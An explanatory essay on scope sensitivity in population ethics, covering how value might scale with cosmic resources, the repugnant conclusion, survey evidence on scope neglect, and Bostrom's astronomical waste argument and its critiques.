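# Scope sensitivity in impartial value theories and how much of the cosmos to use

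## What it means for value to depend on scale

Theories of value disagree about how much the size of an outcome should count. Suppose a good society fills one solar system. How much better would it be if equally good societies filled the galaxy, or every galaxy that people from Earth could ever reach? On some theories, value grows in proportion to the resources used, so a hundred billion flourishing solar systems are a hundred billion times as good as one. On others, the first solar system provides most of the possible value. Which theory is right affects how much of the cosmos a civilisation has reason to use, and what it should be willing to risk in doing so.

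*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future at the small end of this range. In its "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. They settle conflicts by bargaining, Earth is a natural paradise again, and the whole society stays within our solar system. At the large end is the affectable universe, the part of the cosmos that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach or influence. Moorhouse and MacAskill put it at 20 billion galaxies, though this estimate depends on how fast the universe expands. They reckon that a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation that never leaves its home star. If value is proportional to resources, even an ideal society spread over the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible.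 People in the small utopia need not notice the shortfall, because a bigger society would not make any of them better off.

### Impartiality and scope sensitivity

An impartial theory gives a good the same weight wherever and whenever it occurs and whoever enjoys it. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, usually assumes this from the start. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe a population only by the number of individuals at each level of wellbeing, leaving out who they are and when and where they live. If two people on opposite sides of the galaxy swap levels of wellbeing, or if one of them lives a million years later, the description stays the same and so does the population's value.

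A theory is scope-sensitive if the value it assigns to an outcome keeps rising as the outcome contains more good things, and keeps falling as it contains more bad ones. Ngo (2021), in *Scope-sensitive ethics*, uses the term for what he regards as the most important part of utilitarianism. On his definition, a scope-sensitive ethics endorses actions expected to bring about more of the things that make lives go well, or fewer of those that make them go badly, and tends to endorse an action much more strongly when its effect is much larger. Ngo treats scope sensitivity as a matter of degree, and he distinguishes how a theory behaves in far-fetched thought experiments from how it behaves in realistic cases. In his view, average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, is not scope-sensitive in principle, though it may be in practice. A person who lives by rules that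 include saving the world if it is in danger may in practice be nearly as scope-sensitive as a classical utilitarian.

Impartiality and scope sensitivity do not imply each other. An impartial theory can treat everyone's happiness alike and still assign less value to each additional solar system, until the trillionth adds almost nothing. This does not discriminate against any particular system, because the value of adding one depends on how many there already are, and exchanging any two leaves the total unchanged.

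A partial theory can be insatiable. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in a footnote to Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collected series that includes their essay, that many past moral outlooks held it crucial that one's own religion, nation or empire should dominate. Someone with that outlook could well consider two galaxies under their own group's control twice as good as one. Milder partiality is also compatible with a concern for scale. Ngo allows people to favour their families in small matters, provided that such loyalties do not override a general tendency to prioritise larger effects.

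### Measuring value by gambles

We need to define "twice as good" before we can ask how value grows with scale. A ranking is not enough, because we can know that a flourishing galaxy is better than a flourishing solar system without knowing how much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill derive amounts by extending the ranking to gambles in which the bad outcome is extinction. Future X is twice as good as future Y if an even chance of X or extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. If the gamble is better, X is more than twice as good.

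The mathematics behind this is the utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which economists normally apply to one person's preferences. Here it applies to an impartial ordering of prospects, a prospect being a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The ordering has to meet four conditions:

- completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good;
- transitivity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C;
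- continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B;
- independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when the same chance of some third outcome dilutes both.

Any ordering that meets them corresponds to a value function v such that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected v is higher. As with temperature, the zero and the unit are free choices. Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction the value 0. The value 1 goes to a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. The value of any future F between those two is then a probability:

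v(F) = p, where F for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

They call a future with a value above 0.5 mostly-great, and one above 0.9 a eutopia. They concede that the consequences can be hard to accept. If most wonderful-sounding futures score low on this scale, as they go on to argue, then instead of getting one of them for certain, we should often hope for a 60 per cent chance of eutopia, even if the other 40 per cent is extinction.

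The word "hope" matters there because, as Forethought adds in the footnotes to its essay, one may think an outcome more valuable and still think it wrong to choose it, for instance because taking large risks on behalf of other people is very wrong. Greaves makes the same distinction more generally in *Population axiology*. An axiology orders states of affairs from better to worse, but an ethical theory may also include side-constraints, which forbid certain acts however good their results, and prerogatives, which permit people to give their own projects extra weight. Greaves holds that such limits cannot plausibly be so severe that they leave no room for the overall good. Still, someone may believe that 20 billion flourishing galaxies are 20 billion times as good as one, and also that nobody may stake the lives of everyone on Earth to get them.

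Some moral views don't fit the scale, either because they treat certain pairs of outcomes as incomparable, which violates completeness, or because they reject the idea of impartial goodness altogether. The method also includes attitudes to risk in its measure of value. A person who prefers one galaxy for certain to an even chance of two may think two galaxies are less than twice as good as one, or she may think they are exactly twice as good but dislike gambling with them. The definition assigns the same values in both cases, because the four conditions don't allow for a separate dislike of risk.

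In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader objected that favouring more of a good "in expectation" already means valuing it roughly in proportion to its amount. Another replied that one can maximise the expected value of a bounded function of the amount, which rises with every addition but never passes a ceiling.

### Linear, sublinear and bounded value

Once amounts of value have a meaning, one can plot the best achievable value against the resources used. On a linear view, value is proportional to resources, so twice as many stars bring twice the value. On a sublinear view, doubling the resources less than doubles the value, though value may still rise without limit. On a bounded view, there is a fixed amount of value that no outcome exceeds, however large it is. The curve could also bend upwards, so that the second galaxy is worth more than the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill dismiss that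 shape as very implausible, since anyone who held such a view would accept a high probability of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner.

These shapes describe value itself rather than usefulness, which diminishes for almost everything as its quantity grows. The tenth hospital in a town saves fewer lives than the first, but a utilitarian can accept this and still count every life saved equally. Growth can also bring more than proportional returns for a while, through specialisation and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that such practical effects even out at the largest scales, where the universe is roughly uniform and twice the resources support twice as much of the same goods. On that assumption, any remaining bend in the curve comes from a moral judgement.

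A worked example shows how much the shapes differ. Suppose there are 20 billion galaxies with 10¹¹ stars each, or 2 × 10²¹ stars in all. (Tarsney and Thomas speak of hundreds of billions of stars in our galaxy, so 10¹¹ is on the low side.) Suppose too that equally good societies live around every star in use, and let r be the number of those stars. The table gives the value of three futures as a share of the largest.

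| Future | Stars used (r) | Linear: r | Logarithmic: ln(1 + r) | Saturating: r/(r + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 | 5 × 10⁻²² | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| The Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.52 | nearly 1 |
| The affectable universe | 2 × 10²¹ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The three curves are illustrations. Nobody has measured a person's values and found that they follow a logarithm.

Because gambles define the amounts, every entry is also a probability. It is the chance of getting the whole affectable universe, with extinction otherwise, that would be exactly as good as getting the smaller future for certain. On the saturating curve, a flourishing solar system for certain is as good as a 50 per cent chance of the whole affectable universe. On the logarithmic curve, it is as good as a 1.4 per cent chance. On the linear curve, even a 1 in 10²¹ chance is better than the certain solar system.

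If value is logarithmic in resources, equal multiplications of resources add equal value. Going from one star to the Milky Way multiplies resources by 10¹¹, and going from there to the whole affectable universe multiplies them by another 2 × 10¹⁰. The two steps therefore add nearly the same value, and the Milky Way provides about half the total with one 20-billionth of the resources. The logarithmic shares also hardly depend on the astronomical estimates. With four times as many stars per galaxy, the shares of one star and the Milky Way would be 0.014 and 0.53, whereas one star's linear share would fall by three quarters.

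Sublinear value does not guarantee that a small share of the stars is nearly enough. If value grew with the square root of the number of stars, one star would have about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the achievable value and the Milky Way about 7 × 10⁻⁶. Even a ceiling on value does not guarantee it, because the result depends on how many stars it takes to approach the ceiling. The saturating curve r/(r + 1) reaches half its height at one star only because of the 1 in the denominator. With 10¹¹ in its place, the Milky Way gets half the value and one star gets about a hundred-billionth. With 2 × 10²¹, the shares of one star and of the Milky Way are only about twice the linear ones, because everything within reach then lies on the low and nearly straight part of the curve.

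The saturating curve also shows why Ngo wanted to treat scope sensitivity as a matter of degree. The curve never stops rising, so it technically meets the definition of scope-sensitive. But once the Milky Way is full, all the other galaxies together add less than one part in a hundred billion to the value.

Linear views are also unique in being separable, meaning that each parcel of resources contributes its own amount to the total, whatever happens elsewhere. On the saturating curve, the first solar system contributes a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, so someone who holds a saturating view must know how many other settlements there are to value a new one.

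### Four theories of population

So far the unit has been the solar system, with the quality of life in it held fixed. Population ethics takes individuals as its units, and so has to weigh how many there are against how well each of them fares. Let n be the number of individuals who ever live and a their average lifetime wellbeing. Zero marks a neutral life, one that is neither better nor worse for the person who lives it than a life without any experiences. The main theories then have short formulas:

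- the total view: V = n × a
- the average view: V = a
- critical-level views: V = n × (a − c), for some fixed level c
- variable-value views: V = a × g(n), where g rises with n but flattens out towards a ceiling

On the total view, a population is as good as the sum of the wellbeing in it. A critical-level view adjusts this sum so that an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above a level c, which defenders usually set above zero. Variable-value views come from Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983), which starts from the common thought that adding people has more value when there are few than when there are many. Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a version in 1989 under the name "Theory X", and *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2021) traces the full formula to a 1986 paper of his. The formula multiplies average wellbeing by g, a function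 of population size. For small populations g is close to a straight line, so the theory behaves like the total view, but for large ones g is almost flat and only the average still makes a difference.

In this example, population A has ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 90. Population B has ten trillion people, a thousand times as many, each with a wellbeing of 10. For the variable-value view, we use g(n) = n/(n + k), where k is the population at which g reaches half its upper limit.

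| Theory | Value of A | Value of B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 billion | 100,000 billion | B |
| Average | 90 | 10 | A |
| Critical level, c = 5 | 850 billion | 50,000 billion | B |
| Critical level, c = 20 | 700 billion | −100,000 billion | A |
| Variable value, k = 10 billion | 45 | about 10 | A |
| Variable value, k = 10 trillion | about 0.09 | about 5 | B |

The total and average views give fixed answers, but the other two depend on a number that someone has to choose. With a critical level of 20, population B is worse than both A and no population at all, even though everyone in B has a life worth living. The variable-value view can also favor either population. As Tarsney and Thomas observe, g can stay so close to a straight line for so long that the theory agrees with the total view about populations of any given size.

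If the population grows in proportion to the number of stars and quality of life stays the same, these formulas produce the shapes in the earlier table. The total view is linear. A critical-level view is also linear, but its line slopes downwards if lives fall below c, so a galaxy of such lives is a hundred billion times as bad as a solar system of them. The average view is flat, because a second solar system that is as happy as the first adds nothing. A variable-value view with k equal to the population of one solar system gives exactly the saturating column.

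Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the contrast with a world of ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1. One can either raise all of them to 2, or leave them as they are and create n new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better once n exceeds about 6.7 billion, and its advantage grows without limit as n increases. On the average view, creating people also improves the world, but raising everyone to 2 is always better, because the new people can't bring the average above 1.5 even if they fill every galaxy in reach. This assumes that nobody else exists. The average and variable-value formulas count everyone who ever lives anywhere, so a large enough population elsewhere changes what they imply.

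Some people would reject all four formulas, because they see no value in creating people at all. Greaves states their position as a principle of neutrality, which says that adding a person to the world without making anyone else better or worse off makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the principle its best-known slogan when he said he was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, the empty galaxies are a loss only to the extent that people who will exist anyway would have enjoyed them.

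### The repugnant conclusion

The main objection to the total view comes from Derek Parfit, whose original 1984 formulation Ryberg (2019) quotes in *Repugnant Conclusion*. The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with excellent lives, there is a much larger imaginable population that would be better, other things being equal, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living".

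Population A has a total wellbeing of 900 billion. A population whose members each have a wellbeing of 0.1, just enough to make life worth living, would exceed that total with a little over nine trillion people. At the density of common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people to a solar system, nine trillion people need about ninety stars. A civilisation with a whole galaxy would have room for Parfit's imaginary larger population a billion times over. The conclusion also bears on how a civilisation should use a fixed stock of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on the total view the ideal future might contain vast numbers of beings with comparatively low wellbeing, and that a small population of excellent lives would then achieve almost none of the possible value.

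Each of the other three theories blocks the argument. On the average view, the number of people doesn't matter. On a critical-level view with c above 0.1, each barely happy life lowers the larger population's value. On a variable-value view with k at ten billion, a population at 0.1, however large, has a value of at most 0.1, whereas A has 45. This result depends on g having a ceiling. If g rose without limit, a large enough population at 0.1 would have more value than A.

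But all three also lead to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion, which is at least as hard to accept: it can be better to add people whose lives are bad for them than to add people whose lives are good. Suppose there are a hundred people at 50. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to about 49.4, while adding a hundred people at 20 lowers it to 35, so on the average view it is better to add the one miserable life than the hundred decent ones. On a critical-level view with c at 20, adding one life at −10 lowers the value of the world by 30, while adding four lives at +10 lowers it by 40. Lowering c makes such cases less shocking, but a large enough population of lives barely better than c can still outweigh a smaller population of much better lives, and the nearer c is to zero, the closer this comes to Parfit's original case.

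Bossert and colleagues proved that the conflict arises throughout a family of theories. These theories value a population of n equally happy people at f(n) × (a − γ), where a is each person's wellbeing, γ is a reference level of wellbeing, and f never falls as n grows. Setting f(n) = n gives the total view if γ = 0 and a critical-level view if γ is above zero. A constant f gives the average view, and a bounded f gives a variable-value view. For populations with unequal lives, a further assumption is needed: as more and more people at one level join a group, the differences within the original group must eventually become negligible. They show that any theory in the family that satisfies this assumption and avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion.

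Giving up the assumption allows a theory to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but can also lead it to favor inequality. In 1991 Ted Sider constructed geometrism, which ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each one less weight than the one before. The sum has a ceiling at any given level of wellbeing, which blocks the repugnant conclusion, and adding a good life never makes things worse. But if Jim has a wellbeing of 100 and Bob has 20, moving both to 60 counts as a loss, because Jim's wellbeing has more weight. Greaves regards this as unacceptable, and Sider himself offered the theory only as a counterexample.

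Faced with these alternatives, some philosophers keep the total view and accept the conclusion Parfit found repugnant. Bossert and colleagues name J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer among those who have suggested that it may be acceptable. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, find it unacceptable on its face, but they do not think it is a problem only for total utilitarians, since it has been surprisingly difficult to find a theory that avoids it without other very counterintuitive implications.

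## How people respond to numbers: experiments since the 1990s

Bounded views appeal to people partly because something like a common-sense utopia feels about as good as a future can get. People who hold linear views can reply that this feeling deserves little trust, because human feelings respond badly to large numbers in general. Economists and psychologists have collected evidence on that claim since the early 1990s, at first for unrelated reasons.

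### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Exxon faced claims for damage to nature, which could include losses to people who would never fish or sail there but still cared about the place. Market prices don't reflect such losses, so economists estimate them by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. Exxon, which had an obvious interest in the answer, hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to study whether the method was accurate.

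Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked about migratory waterfowl rather than the spill itself. They recruited 1,205 adults in two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Respondents read that waterfowl on the Central Flyway, one of four main migration routes over the United States, were dying in open ponds of waste oil. A new federal rule would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass the cost on through higher prices. After a reminder to think about their income and other expenses, respondents wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. Each person received one of three versions of the questionnaire at random, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

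| Birds saved per year | Share of the 8.5 million birds on the flyway, as described | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 |

When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, the average amount people offered rose by a tenth. Each version had about 285 usable answers, which varied widely, so a larger sample might have confirmed a small real increase. But if every bird counted equally and 2,000 were worth $80, then 200,000 would be worth $8,000. In a companion experiment on oil spills, people asked to name their own figure offered an average of $144 to limit the damage from small spills, but $95 to limit the damage from all spills, including small ones. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the bird survey to pass such a simple test of scope sensitivity.

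### Valuing a typical case

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that respondents were expressing the strength of a feeling in dollars rather than valuing a quantity. People who read about the ponds picture a typical incident, perhaps "an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in black oil, unable to escape", and that picture evokes the feeling. Since 2,000 deaths and 200,000 deaths evoke the same picture, people give about the same dollar amount for both. Kahneman and colleagues call this "judgement by prototype", and they call the resulting disregard for size "extension neglect".

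People tend to neglect quantity in quite different tasks. After an unpleasant film or a painful medical procedure, they judge the whole episode by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. When they draw conclusions from a sample, they pay too little attention to its size.

Kahneman and colleagues collected results from other surveys. McFadden and Leonard (1993) asked residents of four western US states about protecting one wilderness area or all 57. Jones-Lee and colleagues (1995) asked British respondents about preventing road injuries. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell (1995), two leading defenders of contingent valuation, reported a study of deaths from chlorinated drinking water. To make the results comparable, the last column below gives the rise in payment for each doubling of scale, assuming that every doubling has the same proportional effect. The rise would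 be 100 per cent for someone who counted every unit equally.

| What respondents valued | Scale multiplied by | Payment multiplied by | Rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfowl | 100 | 1.1 | 1.4% |
| Wilderness areas | 57 | 1.28 | 4% |
| Avoided road injuries | 3 | 1.29 | 17% |
| Safer drinking water | about 600 | 4 | 16% |

Kahneman and colleagues argue that limited budgets can't explain such flat responses, because the sums are so small. They also doubt that the responses are flat because people want less of a good once they have some of it. Toronto residents would pay only a little more to clean all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean those in one region. Polluters would benefit if that small difference reflected a real lack of interest in the remaining lakes.

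People do notice size under some conditions, such as when the same person sees several quantities in turn. Even then, they seem to treat it as one more feature of the case, adding its effect to those of the other features. Kahneman and Ritov told respondents that several species in a coastal preserve had declined by different percentages, and asked how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to each. A steeper decline raised the contribution by about the same number of dollars for popular species as for unpopular ones. Someone who valued the animals individually would have added more for the species she valued more.

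### What counts as an adequate response

The waterfowl study influenced policy. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration required surveys of this kind to pass a scope test, in which researchers ask separate groups to value different amounts of the same good and check whether their answers differ.

Defenders of the method blamed earlier failures on poor survey technique, and they could point to surveys in which payments rose with the size of the benefit. In 1994 Carson and colleagues reported that people would pay more to undo the harm the pesticide DDT had done to four species near Los Angeles than to help only two of them. Kahneman and colleagues were not persuaded, because the two were obscure fish and the additions were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, so people who valued a list by its most attractive member would give the same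 answers.

The drinking-water study is harder to dismiss, since payments there quadrupled. A fourfold rise passes a test that requires only some increase, but Kahneman and colleagues consider it far too small for a 600-fold difference in risk. They prefer the economist Peter Diamond's add-up test. Under this test, apart from the effect of having less money left, what a person would pay for two goods together should equal what she would pay for the first, plus what she would pay for the second if she already had the first.

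This standard does not require linear value. Someone who would pay $50 to clean one lake, and then only $10 to clean a second, passes if they would pay $60 to clean both. People's actual answers often fail the test anyway. Kemp and Maxwell (1993) found that people would pay $85 to protect the Alaskan coast from oil spills when they considered it alone. When they first named a sum for environmental programmes in general and then divided it up, they allotted 29 cents to the same protection.

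Kevin Boyle, who worked on the waterfowl study, wrote in the foreword to its 2010 edition that it was still difficult to establish whether survey values respond to scale. He also thought that showing each person only one quantity is a harder test than markets set, since shoppers can compare alternatives. In one comparison, values were more sensitive to scale in surveys that let respondents choose among several levels, though such surveys may overstate what people would actually pay by more than contingent valuation does.

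The right answer about the birds is also unclear. A commenter on the online essay *Scope insensitivity* observes that fifty rescued birds may quickly breed to fill their ecological niche, so the number saved is a poor guide to the number alive later. The questionnaire allows a similar defence, because even 200,000 deaths were only about 2 per cent of the birds on the flyway. A respondent who wanted waterfowl to thrive there, and did not care about each bird separately, had some reason to treat the three versions alike. Her value would have been satiable, meaning that a limited amount of what she valued would almost fully satisfy it.

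### Extinction and the size of populations

Psychologists have since asked the public about humanity's future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Derek Parfit's thought experiment with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of all people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, but only the second involves the end of humanity. Schubert and colleagues say that someone who picks the second finds extinction uniquely bad.

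| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing extinction risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
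| Survival leads to a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect what would follow. In both samples of the general public, people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

These answers show whether people count the future at all, but not how they think its value grows with its size, because the descriptions gave its length only as "a very long time" and never varied the length or the number of people. A person who thinks that one flourishing solar system has nearly all possible value can also call extinction uniquely bad, because it would destroy the chance of that solar system.

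Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tried to make the scale more vivid. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. For someone who counted lives equally, even a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction would be as bad as the certain loss of about 760 such cities. Yet the two groups hardly differed in how they divided resources between preventing extinction and needs such as healthcare and education.

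In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues trained half of their 568 participants for 10 to 15 minutes in expected value, which means multiplying the size of each possible result by its probability. Most of the trained group solved the practice problems, but their priorities were the same as those of the untrained group. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be relatively fixed, though participants may also have failed to apply the lesson to extinction, or may already have reasoned in roughly this way. Many may care more about people who are alive now. Answers also depended on context, as they did for the Alaskan coast. In a sample of 185 Americans, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but when another sample of 251 ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average.

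*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the question of how value grows with numbers. In its nine experiments, 5,776 participants judged populations that differed in size and happiness. They considered it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, so they did not share the neutrality about creating people that Narveson's slogan expresses. They favoured populations with a higher total of wellbeing and also those with a higher average. They cared enough about the average to approve of adding suffering people to a miserable world if the new people suffered less than those already there, because this raised the average. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the better total became stronger.

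Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, praises the statistics but warns that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys and that some of the results seem to contradict each other.

### Is the sense of "enough" a mistake?

Defenders of linear value can argue that people picture much the same few happy lives whether they imagine a utopia around one star or across the galaxy. If their feelings depend on what they picture, the two utopias will seem nearly equally good whatever their real values are. Feelings are known to mislead people in this way about injuries and drinking water, and few people would, after thinking it over, defend responding to those cases with so little regard for the numbers. Reflection also seems to move people towards judging by totals.

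These findings are a good reason to distrust a quick feeling that one solar system is nearly enough. They are a much weaker objection to someone who has understood the numbers and still thinks that value levels off. The saturating formula r/(r + 1) depends on the exact number of stars, and a person who accepts it has not miscalculated. Discrediting the feeling also doesn't show that value is linear, because it only removes one piece of evidence for a ceiling and provides no evidence against one.

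The survey payments can't supply the missing curve either. Going from one star to all those within reach takes about 71 doublings. At the waterfowl rate, the whole affectable universe would be less than three times as good as one solar system, but at the drinking-water rate, about 40,000 times as good.

An experiment could separate bias from judgement by asking the same people to compare several pairs: a happy town and a happy solar system, a happy solar system and a happy galaxy, and a happy galaxy and the 20 billion happy galaxies within reach. Someone whose values level off near one solar system should see a huge difference in the first pair and almost none in the others. If she calls the two sides of every pair nearly equal, her answers imply that a happy town is nearly as good as 20 billion happy galaxies. If she rejects that when she compares the two directly, her earlier answers probably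 came from her mental images of the options rather than her values.

As another check, experiments could vary the quality of life. On both the total view and the variable-value view, extra people add more value when everyone is happier. If size added the same amount at every level of happiness, as it did for popular and unpopular species, the answers would fit neither view.

A general difficulty with large numbers should blunt people's responses to suffering as much as to happiness. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes the results of Caviola and colleagues as "asymmetric scope sensitivity", and argues that ordinary views on average give priority to preventing futures with very many miserable beings. If people who understand the numbers keep giving weight to additional misery long after they stop giving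 weight to additional happiness, poor numeracy can't fully explain their responses.

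## Astronomical waste: the 2003 case for using everything in reach

People who hold a linear view, and who distrust the feeling that one solar system is nearly enough, have to count every unused star as a loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to estimate that loss. He observes that stars are already shining on empty space, using up energy that an advanced civilisation could have spent on people with worthwhile lives. He finds that the loss is enormous, but concludes that speed should not be our main concern.

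### Lives lost in each second of delay

Bostrom counts only the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and takes it to have about 10¹³ stars. He multiplies that by the number of people an average star could support. His cautious version allows 10¹⁰ biological people per star, a tenth of the population of common-sense utopia. His other version counts people simulated on computers. He cites one estimate that a star's resources could power 10⁴² computing operations per second, and another that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. He thinks simulating convincing surroundings would take little more computing, so each star could run about 10²⁵ minds at once.

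| | Biological people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| People in the supercluster at one time | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | over 10¹³ | about 10²⁹ |

If lives last about a century, each century of delay means that one full population never lives. Bostrom also mentions a speculative estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on how fast entropy is increasing. But he wants a lower bound, and that estimate assumes a civilisation could use all the lost order, which no known technology comes close to doing.

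Bostrom gets from lost lives to lost value by assuming that the lives would be worth living, and that a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist or because the person lives later. On these assumptions, value is linear in the number of equally good lives. He adds that the conclusion holds even if only a significant part of what matters works this way. Suppose that most of what someone cares about, such as beauty and cultural variety, reaches a ceiling of one unit in the first solar system, but that each flourishing system also adds a billionth of a unit without limit. The Milky Way's 10¹¹ stars then add 100 units, and the 2 × 10²¹ stars of the affectable universe add two trillion. A small linear component can therefore dominate at large scales, though someone whose values have no such component can reject the argument.

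### Why safety matters more than speed

At these rates, settling space one second sooner would add more lives than almost any charity could save. But a civilisation might also never settle space. Bostrom uses the term "existential risk" for the danger that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

To compare the two kinds of loss, let T be the number of years for which the resources stay usable, and p the chance that civilisation survives to use them. If value accumulates at a steady rate, the expected value of starting now is proportional to p × T. A delay of d years that raises the chance of survival by Δ changes this to (p + Δ) × (T − d). The two are equal when

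d = T × Δ/(p + Δ).

If T is a billion years, p is 99 per cent and Δ is one percentage point, d is ten million years. If the initial chance of survival is 50 per cent, d is nearly twenty million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by about one in a hundred million.

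The number of lives per second does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both sides equally. Safety matters more than speed whether each second of delay loses 10²⁹ lives or ten, provided that the usable future is very long compared with any delay we could cause. On a saturating view there is even less reason to hurry, since a civilisation that starts late can still get close to the maximum value. According to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers have mostly used Bostrom's phrase for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion rather than through delay.

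### An acceptable outcome or a better one

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that the utilitarian's task can be simplified to minimising existential risk, which he called priorities "one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb for pursuing the impartial good: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill objects to this rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b marks a baseline in which we waste our efforts, and x marks some action. The action then changes expected value by

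(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving future better or worse. Only the first counts under maxipok. In MacAskill's example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would make all later civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If the future without this government is worth 100, the government gains 1 through safety and loses 5 through quality, but someone following maxipok would still choose it.

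The rule would still be sound if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, and if all we could do was shift probability between those two groups. Bostrom has suggested something like this, on the grounds that many sufficiently good civilisations might converge on the best path over time. MacAskill doubts it. A permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide space between them, and if star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, the original shares could last indefinitely. On a linear view, a group that wastes a tenth of the galaxies reduces the future's value by about a tenth, so outcomes could fall anywhere between the extremes.

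MacAskill still considers existential risk important, but he would give similar attention to any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. His objection also doesn't give us a reason to prioritise speed again. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a one per cent improvement in its quality is worth a delay of about ten million years, and so is a one-percentage-point gain in safety.

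### If only existing people count

The loss described so far consists almost entirely of people who would never exist, and someone who is neutral about making happy people does not count them. Bostrom therefore considers a "person-affecting" utilitarianism, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist. He doubts that this view gives us obligations to many future people, because almost anything we do that has large effects on the future also changes who is born, and so makes few particular individuals better or worse off.

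If nobody now alive survives long enough to benefit from space settlement, existing people would lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life each to extinction, or 240 billion years in total for the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He puts this loss in the same broad range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would still be very important, but it would no longer outweigh everything else.

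However, medical advances might allow some people alive today to live that long, and Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1 per cent. How much that chance is worth depends on how value grows with resources within one life. More money adds little once basic needs are met, and Bostrom observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But future technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value might not level off. If that value keeps growing, even a small chance of billions of years of excellent life could be the main thing at stake for existing people.

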